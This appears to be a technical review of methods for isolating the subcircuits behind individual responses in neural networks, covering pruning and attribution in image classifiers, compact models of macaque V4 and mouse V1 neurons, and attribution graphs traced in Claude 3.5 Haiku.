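Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, separated the mechanisms behind single units in ResNet classifiers without removing anything. For each of a unit's 100 strongest images, they used gradient times activation to score every unit in the layer below. They then grouped the images with similar scores and treated each group as a separate "virtual" unit. One unit's images split into lipstick and boars. The images within each group were more alike than when the researchers grouped them by activity in the unit's own layer. They measured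 this similarity with CLIP, a network that matches images with text. But the clustering algorithm always returns as many groups as the researcher requests, so getting two groups does not by itself show that the unit has two mechanisms.

### Learning a mask

Ranking scores each kernel separately, but gradient descent can select the whole set together by learning a mask, a list of zeros and ones that determines which weights stay. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) froze a network's weights and trained only the mask.

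Gradient descent needs quantities that it can change gradually, and a mask jumps between 0 and 1. Each weight therefore gets an adjustable number, lᵢ, that sets its probability of staying. The computer draws masks at random from these probabilities and uses strict zeros and ones to calculate the output, but treats the mask as smooth when calculating the gradient. Training minimises

error on the chosen task + α Σ lᵢ

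A larger α removes more weights, because a weight has to reduce the error by more to justify staying.

Csordás and colleagues applied this to networks that sort small photographs into ten categories. They trained a mask on nine categories at a time, then tested the masked network on all ten. Accuracy fell sharply for the missing category but hardly at all for the others, so each category depended on some weights that the others did not. A network without its aeroplane weights tended to label aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also often appear against a blue background.

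A researcher could find the subcircuit for a model neuron by replacing the task error with the difference between the neuron's original response and its response in the masked network. Learning a mask accounts for the combined effect of all the removals but requires a separate training run for each target, whereas ActGrad needs only one forward and one backward pass per image.

### When pruning finds the wrong units

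A pruned network can match the original response through a different mechanism. Suppose a target neuron adds the activities of units A and B. A has an activity of 2. B would also reach 2, but a third unit inhibits it completely, so the response is 2. If pruning removes both A and the inhibitory unit, B becomes active and the response is still 2. The pruned network passes the test because of B, which contributed nothing to the original response.

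Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, showed that pruning a real classifier, VGG-16, can keep units that were silent in the full network. They designed a deliberately bad pruning method that repeatedly removes the least important unit among those still active. They ran it on 1,000 photographs, keeping a tenth of the units, and about 69 per cent of those kept had been silent in the full network.

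They also tested an existing method that was not designed to fail. For each unit, it learns a gate (a number that multiplies the unit's activity), and it penalises large gates so that most shrink towards zero. When every gate started at 1, about 8 per cent of the selected units had originally been silent. When the gates started at random values, the selected units differed much more from those that had originally been active.

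Khakzar and colleagues therefore propose keeping the units that contribute most, measured by gradient times activation or by integrated gradients, with zero activity as the baseline. They do not optimise the selection against the output, and an inactive unit scores zero. To check the selection, they generated images that strongly activated the network's output through the selected units alone. For a photograph of figs, the generated images still showed figs when only 2 per cent of the units remained, while most of the pruning methods produced images closer to noise.

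That check tests what the selected units represent, not whether they can reproduce the response without the others. When Khakzar and colleagues build a simplified network from the selected units, they fix the other units at their original activities, which guarantees the same response to that image.

Excluding every silent unit would also be a mistake in a retina model, because a stimulus may make the target fire by silencing a unit that inhibited it during the grey screen. Such a unit gets credit if the baseline is the grey screen, but not if the baseline is zero activity.

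For a single image, scoring kernels once with ActGrad or SNIP largely avoids selecting irrelevant silent units. A silent unit sends no signal forward, and small changes in its input don't affect the target, so the kernels on both sides of it score zero. Methods that rescore after each cut are more likely to select these units, because a unit that has just become active can then get a high score.

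### Circuits for concepts and categories

Much of the later work on image classifiers looks for the circuit behind a concept or category rather than behind one unit's response. In *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) keep a fixed number of units in each layer. They use a form of gradient times activation to score how strongly each unit influences each unit in the next layer, and look for the selection with the highest total score between neighbouring layers. The algorithm goes back and forth through the layers, replacing units until the selection stops changing.

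With five units per layer and 100 photographs of cars, this method recovered all four units in the car circuit that Olah and colleagues had found by hand in InceptionV1, along with other units that respond to cars. Rajaram and colleagues also used it on CLIP, which can mistake a red traffic light for a green one if the image contains the words "green traffic light". Removing the circuit that reads text cut only 6 per cent of the connections in one layer and raised accuracy on such images from 3 to 87 per cent. This is strong evidence that the text circuit caused the errors, but it does not show that the circuit could read text by itself. The researchers do not require their circuits to reproduce the network's output.

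Kwon, Lee and Choi's *Granular Concept Circuits* extracts several circuits from each image, because one image can contain many concepts. The method starts with units whose activity on the image is in the top 1 per cent compared with other images, and traces connections forwards. It keeps a connection if it passes two thresholds: silencing the earlier unit must noticeably reduce the later one's activity, and the two units must share enough of the images that excite them most. The method does not optimise any overall measure. For a photograph of a scoreboard, it found 17 circuits, including ones for sky, flags and a clock.

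Kwon and colleagues tested the circuits by removing all the circuits' units from four convolutional classifiers. This lowered the output by 8.60 on average, compared with 2.35 for the same number of random units and 1.74 for units outside the circuits. However, the method has a serious gap as an explanation of why a target fired, because it sets negative effects to zero and so would leave out the inhibition that shapes many retinal responses.

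Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *EXP-CAM*, start with the image instead. They learn a mask that keeps as few pixels as possible while preserving the activities in several layers and the network's prediction. They then run the masked image through the network, keep the most active channels in each layer, and score the connections between them by multiplying weight by activity. For one photograph of a dog, ResNet-18 made the same prediction from about 5 per cent of the pixels, and its confidence rose from 0.26 to 0.53.

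Suhail and colleagues optimise only the pixels. They identify the circuit afterwards and do not test whether it works without the other channels. Dhamdhere and colleagues also found, by removing filters one at a time, that activity is a poor guide to importance. Suhail and colleagues' method is more useful for finding a simpler stimulus, which a researcher could then use with pruning or scoring.

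In *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, Andrade and Konkle (2025) extend the work of Hamblin and colleagues to AlexNet's 1,000 output units, one for each category. They score individual weights with activation times gradient and remove the lowest-scoring ones until accuracy falls below a set limit. Pruning can raise or lower a unit's responses to all images, so they also readjust the output unit's bias. On new images, the circuits reached 90.9 per cent of the full network's accuracy. Their average "sparsity" was 45.3 per cent. It is unclear from the abstract whether this is the share of weights kept or removed, but about half remained either way.

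An earlier abstract from the same project, *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* (Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle, 2025), reported much smaller circuits. A median of 5 per cent of connections was enough to reach 85 per cent of the original score. With about 13 per cent of connections, the score peaked at a median of 188 per cent of the original. Andrade and colleagues suggest that the full network uses inhibition to settle competition between categories, and that pruning removes some of this inhibition.

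A unit that has lost its inhibition may respond more strongly to its own category, but also to others. The later version subtracts false alarms, which are images that the circuit wrongly assigns to its category. This correction, which does not appear in the earlier abstract, may explain much of the difference in circuit size.

### Stability and the problem with accuracy

Two methods from 2026 also look for circuits that recognise a category. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) study vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information between them. They test each connection between the network's components by replacing the signal it carries with the signal from a copy of the image in which the object has been painted over. If this hardly changes how strongly the network favours the correct category, they leave the connection out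 of the circuit.

Their circuits reached nearly full accuracy on the category with fewer than 10 per cent of the connections. Ranking connections by a version of integrated gradients required about ten times as many for similar accuracy. Direct testing is slower because it takes at least one run per connection, and it does not always give the same circuit. When Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search with different images of the same category, the circuits shared 60 to 80 per cent of their combined connections.

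To deal with this variation, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, repeat the search 1,000 times, leaving out a random selection of the example images each time. They then keep only the parts that the search selects consistently. In the classifier ResNet-101, this reduced the average circuit from 70 to 34 per cent of the channels and raised its accuracy from 83 to 95 per cent.

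The full network scored only 78 per cent on the same test, so the circuits were not simply reproducing its behaviour. Anani and colleagues attribute the circuits' higher accuracy to removing parts that respond to misleading cues. But they test each circuit only on images of its own category, so a circuit that named that category for every image would score 100 per cent. This measure is a poor standard for a subcircuit, which should reproduce the target's response even when the full network is wrong.

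### When to prune and when to score hidden units

Scoring hidden units suits a small model whose channels resemble known cell types. Integrated gradients shows whether a channel's contribution was positive or negative in each time bin, while the pruning scores discard the sign. A physiologist needs the sign to plan an experiment.

Pruning is more useful when the target lies many layers deep, or when the aim is to predict responses to new stimuli. The pruned network can run by itself, unlike a reduced model built from effective weights. Researchers can also use pruning to test whether two responses of the same unit come from different connections.

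The first layer of the retina model has eight channels, so a researcher can run the trained network with every possible selection of them and measure the response directly, without either shortcut. In larger networks, it makes sense to combine the methods by ranking the units with integrated gradients, removing the lowest-ranked ones and measuring the response after each cut. Comparing the remaining units' activities before and after pruning will reveal any that became active only because of it.

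The measurements can change the conclusion a lot. In the earlier example with eleven inputs, unit A had by far the largest score. Removing units one by one would show that A can't make the target fire without at least two of the others, and that all eleven are needed to keep the response within 5 per cent of the original.

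## Shrinking the whole model first: neurons of the visual cortex

A subcircuit can be a tiny fraction of a network and still be too large to understand. Networks that predict responses in the visual cortex, the region of the brain that processes signals from the eyes, often have tens of millions of parameters (weights and other learned numbers). Keeping only 0.1 per cent of a network with 60 million parameters would leave 60,000. The alternative is to compress the model first, by training a much smaller network to give the same responses, and then look for circuits in that network.

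In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) shrank a model of neurons in V4, a middle stage of the macaque monkey's visual cortex where neurons respond to edges, curves, colours and textures. The group started with a model of 60 million parameters and ended with a separate model for each neuron, with about 12,000 parameters. That is 5,000 times fewer according to the paper, though Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's press release, *AI, monkey brains, and the virtue of small thinking*, gives the reduction as about 1,000 times. The more detailed numbers below come from the group's November 2023 preprint, *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*. Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2020), in *Interpretable modeling of neurons in cortical area V4*, had earlier tried compressing V4 models because hundreds of filters were too many to interpret.

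### The recordings and the large model

Three monkeys looked at a dot on a screen while images flashed for a tenth of a second each. A grid of 96 electrodes in V4 recorded the spikes, and the response to an image was the number of spikes between 50 and 150 milliseconds after the image appeared. Most sessions covered about 50 neurons and 2,000 images, and the training sessions together included about 78,000 different images. Some electrodes probably picked up several cells, so a "neuron" in this study may be a small group of cells.

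Two thousand images are too few to train a deep network from scratch, so the group passed each image through the early and middle layers of the trained classifier ResNet50 without changing its weights. They then trained an ensemble of 25 smaller networks to predict responses from ResNet50's features, and averaged their predictions. Each network makes different mistakes, and averaging cancels some of them.

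Cowley's group also used the model to choose some of the images. Between sessions they ran the ensemble on 500,000 photographs, picked the ones for which its members' predictions differed most, and showed those to the monkeys. Other images were "gaudy" versions of photographs, with every colour value pushed to its maximum or minimum. Training on these unusual images gave better predictions for ordinary photographs than training on the same number of ordinary photographs.

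For the median neuron, the ensemble explained 60 per cent of the variation in responses to new images, after a correction for the neuron's own variability. The usual method, a weighted sum of ResNet50's features, explained 45 per cent.

### Distillation and pruning

Distillation trains a small "student" network to imitate the predictions of a large "teacher". Cowley and colleagues ran the ensemble on 12 million photographs and used its predictions to train one student for each of 219 neurons. When they trained a student-sized network directly on the recordings, it explained only 11 per cent of the variation because it overfitted to a few thousand noisy responses. A teacher can supply any number of noise-free responses, but the student also learns the teacher's errors.

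The student has five layers of 100 filters and a readout that weights each position in the last layer's maps. From the second layer on, each filter is a 5-by-5 grid of weights that slides over a single incoming map, and a separate set of mixing weights combines the results. Linking 100 channels to 100 others this way takes 12,500 weights (2,500 for the grids and 10,000 for the mixing), whereas a separate grid for every pair would take 100 × 100 × 25 = 250,000. By this count, the whole student has about 136,000 weights. Distillation made the model roughly 440 times smaller, and pruning shrank it by another factor of about eleven.

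To prune a student, the group ran it on 5,000 photographs and ranked the filters in each layer by how much their activity varied from image to image. Working back from the readout to the first layer, they removed as many of the least variable filters as they could while keeping 90 per cent of the variation in each layer's output. The preprint's main text gives a different stopping rule, a 5 per cent loss of accuracy compared with the ensemble. They then retrained the pruned student on the teacher's predictions.

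In a large classifier, a unit's activity is a poor measure of its importance. Ranking units by activity does less harm here because the student model only has to predict one neuron's responses, and retraining can compensate for removing the wrong unit.

The finished models had a median of 164 filters, compared with about 150,000 in the ensemble, and explained 55 per cent of the variation instead of 60. The compact models and the ensemble nearly always predicted the same neurons well, so the loss did not fall mainly on one type of neuron. But 164 is not a minimum, because the number of filters left depends on the order of pruning. When the group pruned from the first layer forwards, the median was 264.

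### Trying the small models on the monkeys

A model can predict responses to ordinary photographs and still be wrong about what a neuron responds to most. Cowley and colleagues therefore used the compact models to choose or construct images, and showed them to two of the monkeys in later sessions. Photographs chosen to excite a particular neuron drew about 2.4 times its average response, and synthetic images about 2.5 times. The group also altered photographs so slightly that they looked much the same. Changes meant to excite the neurons raised responses by 84 per cent on average, and those meant to suppress them lowered responses by 33 per cent.

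Electrodes can shift between sessions, so the group first had to match each model to a recorded neuron. They did this using the responses to the other images in the session, which may have made the models look slightly better than they were.

The models predicted that the synthetic images would excite the neurons far more than the best photographs would, by an average of 112 spikes per second, but the real neurons responded about equally to both. A subcircuit extracted from a synthetic image could therefore explain a response that the real neuron never gives. For these models, it is safer to extract the subcircuit from a photograph that strongly excites the neuron.

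### Shared filters and the consolidation step

In nearly all the compact models, the first three layers kept around 50 filters each, and the later layers usually kept only five to ten. The group calls the sudden narrowing after layer 3 the consolidation step. It also appeared when they reversed the order of pruning, so the order did not cause it. But every student had the same five-layer design, so these results don't show whether a network with a different design would narrow at the same point.

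The early layers are also similar across models. Their filters have similar patterns of weights, and they respond similarly to a set of 10,000 photographs. But the models' final outputs have little in common, with an average squared correlation of 0.11 between pairs of models.

If the early layers do much the same thing for every neuron, one set should work for all of them. The group trained a single model in which all 219 neurons shared the first three layers. With only ten filters in each shared layer, it predicted the responses better than the weighted sum of ResNet50's features, and accuracy levelled off at around 50 filters per layer. Random filters in the shared layers did worse, so the particular filters matter.

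To learn why one of these model neurons responds to curves and another to dots, a researcher can start at the consolidation step, because the earlier layers supply roughly the same features to both.

### A model neuron that detects dots

To show how such an analysis works, Cowley and colleagues picked the compact model whose strongest images looked most like dots. They placed a dot where the model responded most strongly and varied its radius from 2 to 22 pixels. The response peaked at about 5 pixels. The model had no dot-shaped filter, which would have been the obvious explanation for this preference.

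They then removed one filter at a time by setting its weights to zero, without retraining, and scored how much the model's preference for dot size changed:

score = Σ(r′ − r)² / Σr²

Here r is the intact model's response to a dot of a given size and r′ is the response after removing the filter, each minus its own average over all sizes. A filter therefore scores 0 if removing it shifts every response by the same amount, and 1 if the response no longer depends on size without it.

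For example, if the model responds to three sizes with 0, 6 and 0, the values of r are −2, 4 and −2. A removal that changes the responses to 1, 4 and 1 scores 6/24 = 0.25. A removal that eliminated the preference would score 1, but so would one that strengthened it by doubling the responses to 0, 12 and 0. The preprint shows the response curves for several filters, which makes it easy to tell these two cases apart.

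Almost every filter in the first three layers scored below 0.5, but one filter in layer 4 scored close to 1. Layer 4 has so few filters left that removing one can cut off most of the signal, so the high score is better evidence of where the signal passes than of how the model detects dots.

To detect filters that can substitute for each other, the group also removed layer 3's 54 filters one by one without restoring any, each time choosing the filter whose removal made the least difference. They could remove about 40 before the preference for small dots changed much. They examined the last 12 and found that six formed a simple mechanism. The others seemed redundant or had weaker effects.

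Four of the six filters are excitatory, and each responds to a different corner of the dot's outline, such as the curve at its upper left. The other two are inhibitory and respond to long, straight edges. The model adds the six outputs at each position, applies a threshold and passes the result to layer 4. The four excitatory filters shift their responses towards the centre of a small dot, where they coincide. The corners of a large dot are too far apart for the responses to coincide, and its long edges activate the inhibitory filters.

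The made-up numbers below show how these effects combine, assuming a bias of −1 at every position.

| Dot | Excitation | Inhibition | Sum after the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 0.8 at one position | 0 | 0 |
| Small | 4 at one position | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Large | 1.5 at each of four positions | 2 at each | 0 |

A tiny dot excites the four filters too weakly to pass the threshold. Without the inhibitory filters, the small dot would produce a response of 3, and the large dot would produce 0.5 at each of four positions, for a total of 2. The model would still respond most to the small dot, but much less selectively.

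The evidence for this circuit is uneven. The cumulative removal shows that about a dozen layer 3 filters are enough to keep most of the preference for size when the other layers are intact. The evidence for the six filters comes from tracking their activity for small and large dots, and the preprint doesn't report running the model with only those six in layer 3. Removing filters in a different order might have left a different dozen.

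The six filters do not fully explain the model's response to dots either. The model responds most to about three dots together, and the group traced this mainly to later layers, which pick out the edge of the whole area the dots occupy. With one dot this area is too small to match the readout's weights, and with many it is too large. The filters that layer 3 could lose may also have other functions, such as suppressing background texture.

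The group proposes that a dot-detecting V4 neuron in the brain receives excitation originating in neurons tuned to small curves and inhibition originating in neurons tuned to large edges, both in the earlier visual areas V1 and V2. The group also predicts that single V1 and V2 neurons contribute, directly or through other cells, to many V4 neurons with different preferences. Researchers could test both ideas by tracing the connections or silencing some of the cells.

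In a later session, the group tested five other dot-detecting models and confirmed that V4 contains neurons that respond to dots. The matching neurons preferred particular sizes, numbers and positions of dots. In four of the five, the synthetic images also drew stronger responses than ordinary photographs. But the model the group dissected was not among the five and came from a different monkey, so the session did not test its circuit in any of these neurons.

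The circuit also doesn't explain the timing of the neuron's spikes, because these models predict a single spike count for each still image. The group is now extending them to video, according to Pecchia's *Small models, big insights into vision*, a Carnegie Mellon University news article.

### Earlier and later visual areas

The 2026 paper by Cowley and colleagues reports strong compression for V1, the first stage of the visual cortex, and for IT, a late stage involved in recognising objects. ScienceBlog's *Shrunken AI Models Reveal How the Brain's Visual Neurons Actually Work*, a second-hand account, puts the number of shared filters needed at five for V1, about ten for V4 and sixty for IT. The V4 figure matches the ten filters per layer at which the preprint's shared model overtook the ResNet50 method, so all three counts are probably the number needed to meet that modest standard, rather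 than to reach the best possible accuracy.

Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions about V1 without a teacher model. For *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, they recorded from mice that each viewed roughly 30,000 to 50,000 images, and also used existing recordings from monkeys. They removed layers from a four-layer model until its accuracy fell. A two-layer version explained 71 per cent of the explainable variation in the mouse responses, compared with 73 per cent for the four-layer model. In the monkeys, both versions explained 56 per cent.

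The first layer needed only 16 filters. The second needed 320 to predict all the neurons together. When Du and colleagues gave each neuron its own second layer, an average of 32 filters was enough in mice and 7 in monkeys, with no loss of accuracy. As in V4, the neurons could share a small set of early filters but combined them differently. Training small models directly on the recordings worked here, probably because the mouse recordings covered far more images and V1 responses need fewer stages to predict.

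They used these "minimodels" to find where tolerance to variation comes from. Some V1 neurons respond similarly to different pieces of the same texture. In the minimodels, most of this tolerance appeared at the last step, which sums activity over positions and filters, rather than building up gradually from layer to layer.

### A new network or a part of the old one

Pruning without retraining keeps part of the original network, whereas distillation produces a different network that gives similar responses but may compute them differently.

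For example, suppose a target's response is the smaller of two inputs, x₁ and x₂. One network could compute this as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and another as x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The networks are the same size and give the same response to every stimulus. If x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 5, the inhibitory hidden unit is silent in the first network, and removing it changes nothing. In the second network its activity is 2, and removing it raises the response from 3 to 5. A student could copy the first network's responses perfectly while learning the second network's mechanism, and comparing responses would not reveal the difference.

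A subcircuit cut out of the original network is evidence that this part of the network produced the response, while a compact model is evidence that a mechanism this small can predict the neuron about as well as the large model does. Someone studying a classifier or a language model usually needs the first kind of evidence, because they want to understand the original network.

For a recorded neuron, the choice is less obvious. The V4 ensemble serves only to predict responses, and much of it is a network trained to classify photographs. We have no more reason to expect the monkey's internal mechanism to resemble the ensemble's than the student's, and the student's is much easier to test. The retina model is in between, since its few layers and channels were meant to correspond to the retina's stages and cell types.

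A compact model's mechanism is more credible if it reappears when someone distils the same neuron again from different random starting weights or into a student with a different number of layers. The similar early filters in the V4 models are encouraging, but all those students had the same design and teacher.

The two approaches also work well together. A compact model has to handle every photograph, so most of its filters may be irrelevant to a particular response. Cowley and colleagues first used distillation and pruning to get a model small enough to examine. They then removed filters without retraining, which narrowed the preference for dot size to a dozen filters in layer 3. They showed this for the compact model, not for the ensemble.

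### One filter for each moment of speech

Another way to simplify a large model is to replace it with a different linear model for each stimulus. Keshishian, Akbari and colleagues did this for the human auditory cortex in *Estimating and interpreting nonlinear receptive field of sensory neural responses* (2020). Five people with epilepsy, who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, listened to half an hour of stories. The researchers trained a network for each electrode to predict its signal from the last 400 milliseconds of sound. Each signal reflects the firing of many nearby neurons, so the models do not represent single cells.

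For a given stimulus, the group removed all the ReLU units that were at zero and treated the others as linear. This leaves a chain of weighted sums, and multiplying the weights together gives one filter for the whole network. The filter, plus a constant if the units have biases, reproduces the response to that stimulus exactly.

In the example of the smaller of two inputs, the filter has a weight of 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂ when x₁ is smaller, and the reverse when x₂ is smaller. Both versions of the network give the same filters, even though their hidden units behave differently. The method is robust because any two networks that compute the same function have the same filters, but this also means you can't tell from the filter which hidden units produced the response. The earlier step of removing the units at zero is more useful for finding a subcircuit, because it leaves the response to that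 stimulus unchanged in any ReLU network. The remaining network may still be large, and it omits any inhibitory units that the stimulus silenced.

Keshishian and colleagues used the filters to describe how processing changes during speech. A filter could change in strength, change in shape, or keep its shape while shifting back in time, which prolongs the effect of a brief sound. The shape changes and time shifts were stronger in the superior temporal gyrus, which is mostly a later stage of hearing, than in the region containing the primary auditory cortex. *Large-scale single-neuron speech sound encoding across the depth of human cortex* later applied the method to single neurons.

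### Reducing a detailed model of one cell

The same question arises inside a single neuron. A neuron in the cortex receives thousands of inputs along its branches (dendrites), and detailed simulations calculate the electrical currents in each stretch of dendrite. *Network-neuron interactions underlying sensory responses of layer 5 pyramidal tract neurons* (Bast, Fruengel and colleagues, 2024) reduced such simulations to a short formula for one situation, the deflection of a single whisker in an anaesthetised rat.

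They searched the simulated inputs for the best predictor of a spike and found a weighted count of active synapses (the contacts through which other cells send signals), with excitatory synapses adding to the count and inhibitory ones subtracting from it. A synapse's weight depends on how long ago it was active and on its distance from the cell body, falling to about zero at half a millimetre away. The formula also subtracts a penalty if the cell has just fired, then converts the total into a probability of firing.

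For the first cell they tried, the weighted count alone ranked a moment with a spike above one without 94.9 per cent of the time, and adding the penalty raised this to 99.0 per cent. The formula correctly predicted whether the cell would fire within 25 milliseconds of the deflection in 96.7 per cent of trials, the best result among seven simulated cells. The average was 90.9 per cent and the lowest was 85.0 per cent.

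Because the count is a simple sum, Bast and colleagues could divide it among the sources of the input. When the cell's main whisker moved, the extra input came first from the thalamus, which relays touch signals to the cortex, and then from a group of cells deep in the cortex. When a neighbouring whisker moved, most of the extra input came from the deep cells. Removing these cells' extra activity from the formula weakened the responses, especially to neighbouring whiskers, which agrees with the researchers' earlier experiment on living rats.

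Like distillation, this reduction produces a new model rather than keeping part of the old one. Complicated electrical events, including calcium spikes, still occurred in the simulated dendrites. The formula predicted the trials with calcium spikes, 18 per cent of those examined, about as well as the others. Bast and colleagues expect other situations to need other formulas. Awake rats more often respond to a whisker deflection with bursts of spikes, which this formula cannot reproduce.

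## Tracing what activates a feature in a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a piece of text, called a prompt, it predicts what comes next by scoring every token that could follow. To learn why the model continued a prompt in a particular way, a researcher treats the prompt as the stimulus and the score of the chosen token as the response. The response can also be the activity of a component inside the model, such as one that becomes active when the text concerns Texas.

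The models in this section are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. The strengths of the links between tokens make up the attention pattern, which the model recomputes for every prompt. The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), is a set of hidden units, much like those in the retina model, that processes one token at a time.

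### Replacing units with sparse features

Many of these hidden units respond to several unrelated things, as some units in image classifiers do. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has units and so spreads concepts over several units. For example, two units could represent Texas as (1, 0), music as (0, 1) and cooking as (1, 1). This works as long as the three topics rarely occur together. But the first unit is equally active for Texas and cooking, so its activity alone does not identify the topic.

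The usual remedy is sparse coding. The researcher trains a second network, called a transcoder, to produce the same output as an MLP from the same input. The transcoder has far more units than the MLP, and a penalty during training keeps nearly all of them inactive on any one token. These units are called sparse features, and many of them respond to something a person can name. Training a transcoder is closer to distillation than to pruning, because it creates a new network that may compute the MLP's output in a different way.

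Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features takes input at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Ameisen's group trained one with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. On average, 235 features were active per token.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of what contributed to one response to one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible output tokens and some error terms.

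The first step is to replace the MLPs with the transcoder's features. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer research model, using prompts from which they had removed the easiest. The substitute's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of them. That is too inaccurate for explaining a particular response, so they correct the substitute separately for each prompt. They run the original model, measure how much the features' output differs from the MLPs' at each layer and token, and add the difference as a fixed error term. They also hold constant the attention pattern and the normalisation factors, which rescale the residual stream according to its overall size.

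The corrected substitute then gives exactly the original output. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the match also holds only for the prompt on which the error terms were computed.

Fixing attention and normalisation leaves only the features' own thresholds as nonlinear steps. The direct contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t is therefore a simple product:

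A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the source's activity, and w(s→t) sums all the direct routes from the source to the target. The sensitivity w is constant, so we don't need to add it up in small steps as integrated gradients does. The contributions from features, tokens and error terms sum to the target's total input before its threshold.

Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives the following made-up contributions:

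| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Features for Texas | 3.0 |
| Features for naming a capital | 1.5 |
| Error terms | 0.8 |
| Features for another city | −0.5 |
| **Total** | **4.8** |

Each of these features has a threshold. If the total reaches it, the feature's activity equals the total, and otherwise the activity is zero. With a threshold of 2, the total of 4.8 gives an activity of 4.8. Without the Texas features, the total would be 1.8 and the activity would be zero, so removing them would lower the activity by 4.8 rather than by the 3.0 they add to the total.

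A full graph can have millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen's group converts the absolute value of each contribution into a share of its target's input, so strong inhibition counts as much as strong excitation. The Texas features supply 3.0 out of 5.8, or 52 per cent. If features for Dallas supply half the input to the Texas features, their influence by this route is 26 per cent. The group adds up all such routes to the output to get each node's total influence, then keeps the nodes that together account for about 80 per cent of the influence of all nodes. This usually removes nine nodes out of ten.

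The group calls its cut-off arbitrary. For one prompt, four different cut-offs left between 27 and 236 nodes:

| Nodes left | Share of important inputs accounted for |
|---|---|
| 236 | 87% |
| 137 | 83% |
| 55 (default) | 70% |
| 27 | 58% |

Even 55 nodes are hard to follow, so the researchers finally group features with similar roles by hand.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The graph contained two routes to this answer. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The other went directly from Dallas to Austin, as would be expected if the model had memorised a link between them.

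The graph describes the substitute model, so the group tested it by changing the original model's activity. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals. In the most convincing test, they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". It would not have done this if it relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin.

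Ameisen and colleagues also ran a broader check on 20 prompts. They removed each graph's features from the original model, one at a time, and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.72, which is good support for the graphs' general outline. However, predictions were much less accurate many layers after the change than a few layers after it.

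The interventions have weaknesses too. Setting features to zero often changes the output too little, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism, so the researchers set them to negative values instead. They also hold the original model's attention pattern fixed during these tests. This guarantees that some direct effects match the graph, so the informative results are those that depend on several steps.

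### How often the graphs help

Lindsey and colleagues report that they got "satisfying insight" from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even they capture only a small part of what the model computes.

Attention causes many of the failures because the graph takes attention patterns as given, even when they are what needs explaining. Suppose a story mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question, the graph similarly traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt without showing how the model had identified the right option.

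Error terms cause other failures, because nothing in the graph explains where they come from. When Haiku refused a request for malicious software that was written in scrambled spelling, the group could not trace what had triggered the refusal, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms.

The graphs also omit inactive features, although a response may depend on those features staying inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which other features suppress when a question is about someone famous. The researchers found this by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with a baseline prompt about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

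Even choosing which feature to trace can be difficult. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, because each feature covered only some of the contexts. Tracing one of these features therefore explains only part of why the model produced the word.

### Doubts about the features

A cross-layer transcoder can make a circuit look shorter than it is. Suppose that in the original model A activates B, and B activates C. A single transcoder feature that responds to A can supply the outputs of both B and C, so the graph shows A driving C directly. The transcoder's output would be right, but the graph would wrongly predict that suppressing B lets C stay active. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small logical network whose mechanism is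 known, and finds that the penalty for active features can encourage this error. The paper also gives preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models.

Ameisen's group had seen a possible case of this in an analogy about Copenhagen and Denmark. A version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into one layer. Merging makes the graph easier to read and does little harm if the chain only repeats the same signal. But in the layer-by-layer version, Copenhagen and Denmark features also reinforced each other, and the merged graph left this out.

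The model's original units may also work better for tracing circuits than earlier comparisons suggested. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that those comparisons often used the MLP's output, where the units' signals are already mixed together. Scoring the hidden units instead was enough on its own to make circuits about 100 times smaller in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, on the task of choosing a singular or plural verb. With a scoring method that replaces each nonlinear step with a linear approximation, about 200 units reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly while every other unit was held at its mean. That is about as few as with sparse features, without a second network or error terms.

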